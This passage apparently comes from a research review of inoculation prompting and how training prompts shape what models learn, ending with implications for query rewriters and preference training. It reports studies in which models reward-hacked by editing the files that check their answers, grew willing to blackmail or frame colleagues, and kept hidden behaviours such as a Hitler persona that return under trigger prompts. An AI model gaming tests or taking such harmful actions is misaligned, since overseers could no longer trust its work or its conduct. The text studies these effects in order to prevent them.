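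Every training response in the coding experiment cheated, yet with two of the four wordings, the model solved more problems after training than before. The researchers suggest that the model learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating examples without learning to cheat by default.

Irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much less well, so the benefit does not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. The exact wording of a relevant instruction also matters. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but the same sentence beginning with "Respond" was far less effective.

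Instructions that strongly elicited the behaviour before training tended to work best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth case used an untuned base model that didn't follow the instructions.

As a side effect, inoculation made two of the six trained models more willing to misbehave when a prompt asked them to. One of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, also complied more often with harmful requests in general. Adding the instructions to clean data usually did no harm, though it reduced instruction following for the model trained on Reddit replies.

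Tan and colleagues' explanation is that an instruction makes the response less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general behavior. For example, suppose the model gives the first Spanish word of a solution a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. Supervised training pushes up that word's logit, the raw score behind its probability, in proportion to one minus the probability, which the instruction cuts from 0.99 to 0.05.

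### Changed prompts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates new responses throughout training, so an instruction added to the prompt can change both the responses and what the model learns from them. Developers can include the instruction when sampling responses, when updating the model, or both.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) used the same prompt for both sampling and training. In this testbed, a model solves arithmetic puzzles but can cheat by editing the file that checks its answer. The researchers added a sentence to the training prompts saying that the test would then "pass perfectly". After training, two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time when the sentence was present and almost never when it was absent.

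Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether the prompt also affects how far bad behavior spreads beyond the training task. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, gave it hints on how to cheat, and rewarded it for passing the tests. Models that learned to cheat also became more willing to take harmful actions in simulated scenarios, such as blackmail or framing a colleague. On a combined measure of misalignment, the five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

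In other runs, the researchers added to the system prompt that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. They kept this addition for both sampling and training, then removed it for the misalignment tests. The model still learned to cheat, but it scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to. Jose and Stastny modelled the experiment on one that Anthropic published in November 2025, which they say had the same outcome. They also cite a replication by the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit, so the effect seems to depend on the model or the set-up.

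Jose and Stastny then moved the message from the prompt to earlier training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debate. When it learned to cheat under the ordinary prompt, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. The reassurance worked in the training prompt but not in earlier training, at least with this model and this many documents.

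*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes another method, called recontextualization, in which the model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and the developer trains on those answers under a prompt that permits it. The first prompt should make bad responses rarer, and the second should stop the remaining ones from becoming the default. Tan and colleagues report that the method can reduce the exploitation of badly specified rewards. They also cite a case study by some of the same researchers in which removing an explanatory context from the training prompt increased reward hacking. A developer who samples under a rewritten prompt but stores the original one also removes the context that explained the response.

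### The behaviour returns with the prompt

Inoculation makes a behaviour depend on the training prompt but does not remove the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that even the system prompt "You write secure code" could bring misalignment back in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested how similar a prompt must be to the training prompt to bring back the trained behaviour. One dataset contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography among 3,000 harmless examples. GPT-4.1 models trained on it without an inoculation prompt gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those 90. The researchers then trained ten models with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without that prompt, seven of the ten named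 themselves as Hitler in at most 1% of responses, but the rate was close to 100% when the prompt was present. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also produced substantial rates, as did prompts that shared only a few words with the original. But for models trained with another inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought the behaviour back.

Dubiński and colleagues also compared training a model on its own responses (on-policy) with training it on another model's (off-policy). GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each wrote deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under the same inoculation prompt, and the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on one set or the other. On unrelated questions with the inoculation prompt included, about 12% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after training on its own responses, compared with 22% after training on Qwen's. Prompts with similar wording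 but a harmless or opposite meaning had no effect on the GPT-4.1 model trained on-policy. But on-policy training didn't help Qwen3-32B.

These tests used the same prompts for sampling and training but varied who wrote the responses. They therefore don't measure the effect of storing a model's responses under a different prompt, but they suggest that poorly matched responses can have wider side effects.

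Africa and Holmes report how often models cheated on coding problems after a version of inoculation that also mixes clean examples into the training data. When tested without the instruction, the inoculated Qwen3.6-27B cheated on 4.9% of new problems, compared with 96.3% after training with no inoculation. With the instruction restored, it cheated on 75.6%, compared with 31.5% for the untrained model given the same instruction.

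The paper's own method replaces the English instruction with a new token, which the developer removes from the vocabulary before release so that users can't type it. This lowered the rate with the instruction from 75.6% to 29.7% and barely changed the rate without it. The method failed for sycophancy and harassment, and on two of three models an attacker with access to the weights could recover part of another hidden behaviour.

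### From added instructions to rewritten queries

These experiments help to predict when training on $x'$ will affect behaviour on $x$, although a query rewriter isn't an inoculation prompt. If the rewrite accounts for what is distinctive about a response, the policy can learn to give that response only when asked. For example, a policy trained on "Rewrite this email to my manager in a formal tone" may become better at formal emails without becoming more formal when someone types "make this better, its for my boss". If the rewrite only corrects the spelling, it doesn't account for anything distinctive about the response, so what the policy learns should carry over more fully to $x$.

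Training on the rewritten prompt therefore gives some protection against the rewriter's misreadings. The policy learns to remove duplicates when a prompt mentions them, but its response to "python list remove" may change little. This also means the policy may improve little on raw queries, even if the rewriter is good. Training on the original prompt passes on both the benefits of good rewrites and the rewriter's mistakes.

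This prediction is uncertain because all the inoculation experiments described here used supervised training or reinforcement learning, not preference pairs. Tan and colleagues' explanation also doesn't fully carry over to DPO. For two one-token responses, DPO pushes the logits apart with a gradient of size $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$, which starts at $\beta/2$ whether the prompt gave the chosen response a probability of 0.01 or 0.95. In supervised training, an instruction that makes the chosen response unsurprising weakens the update, but it would not weaken this push. If surprise is the main mechanism, inoculation should work less well with DPO. A direct test could use the previous section's design, but with the same rated pairs stored once with the original prompts and once with the rewrites.

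A product that rewrites queries can also mix the versions by accident. Suppose an image generator expands "cat in a hat" into a long description that specifies a watercolour. The user wanted a photograph, so they click thumbs-down. They are rating the picture against what they had in mind, so the rating prompt is in effect the original. If the developer logs only the text that the image model received, the training prompt will be the rewrite. The image model then learns to avoid watercolours when a prompt specifies one, even though it was the rewriter that wrongly added the watercolour.

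To prevent this, the developer has to log both versions of the prompt and record which one each judge saw. Rating a sample of pairs against both versions would also help find misreadings. In the Python example, A wins under the rewrite and B wins under the original. Such a reversal is a reason to correct the rewriter before training the policy on its output.
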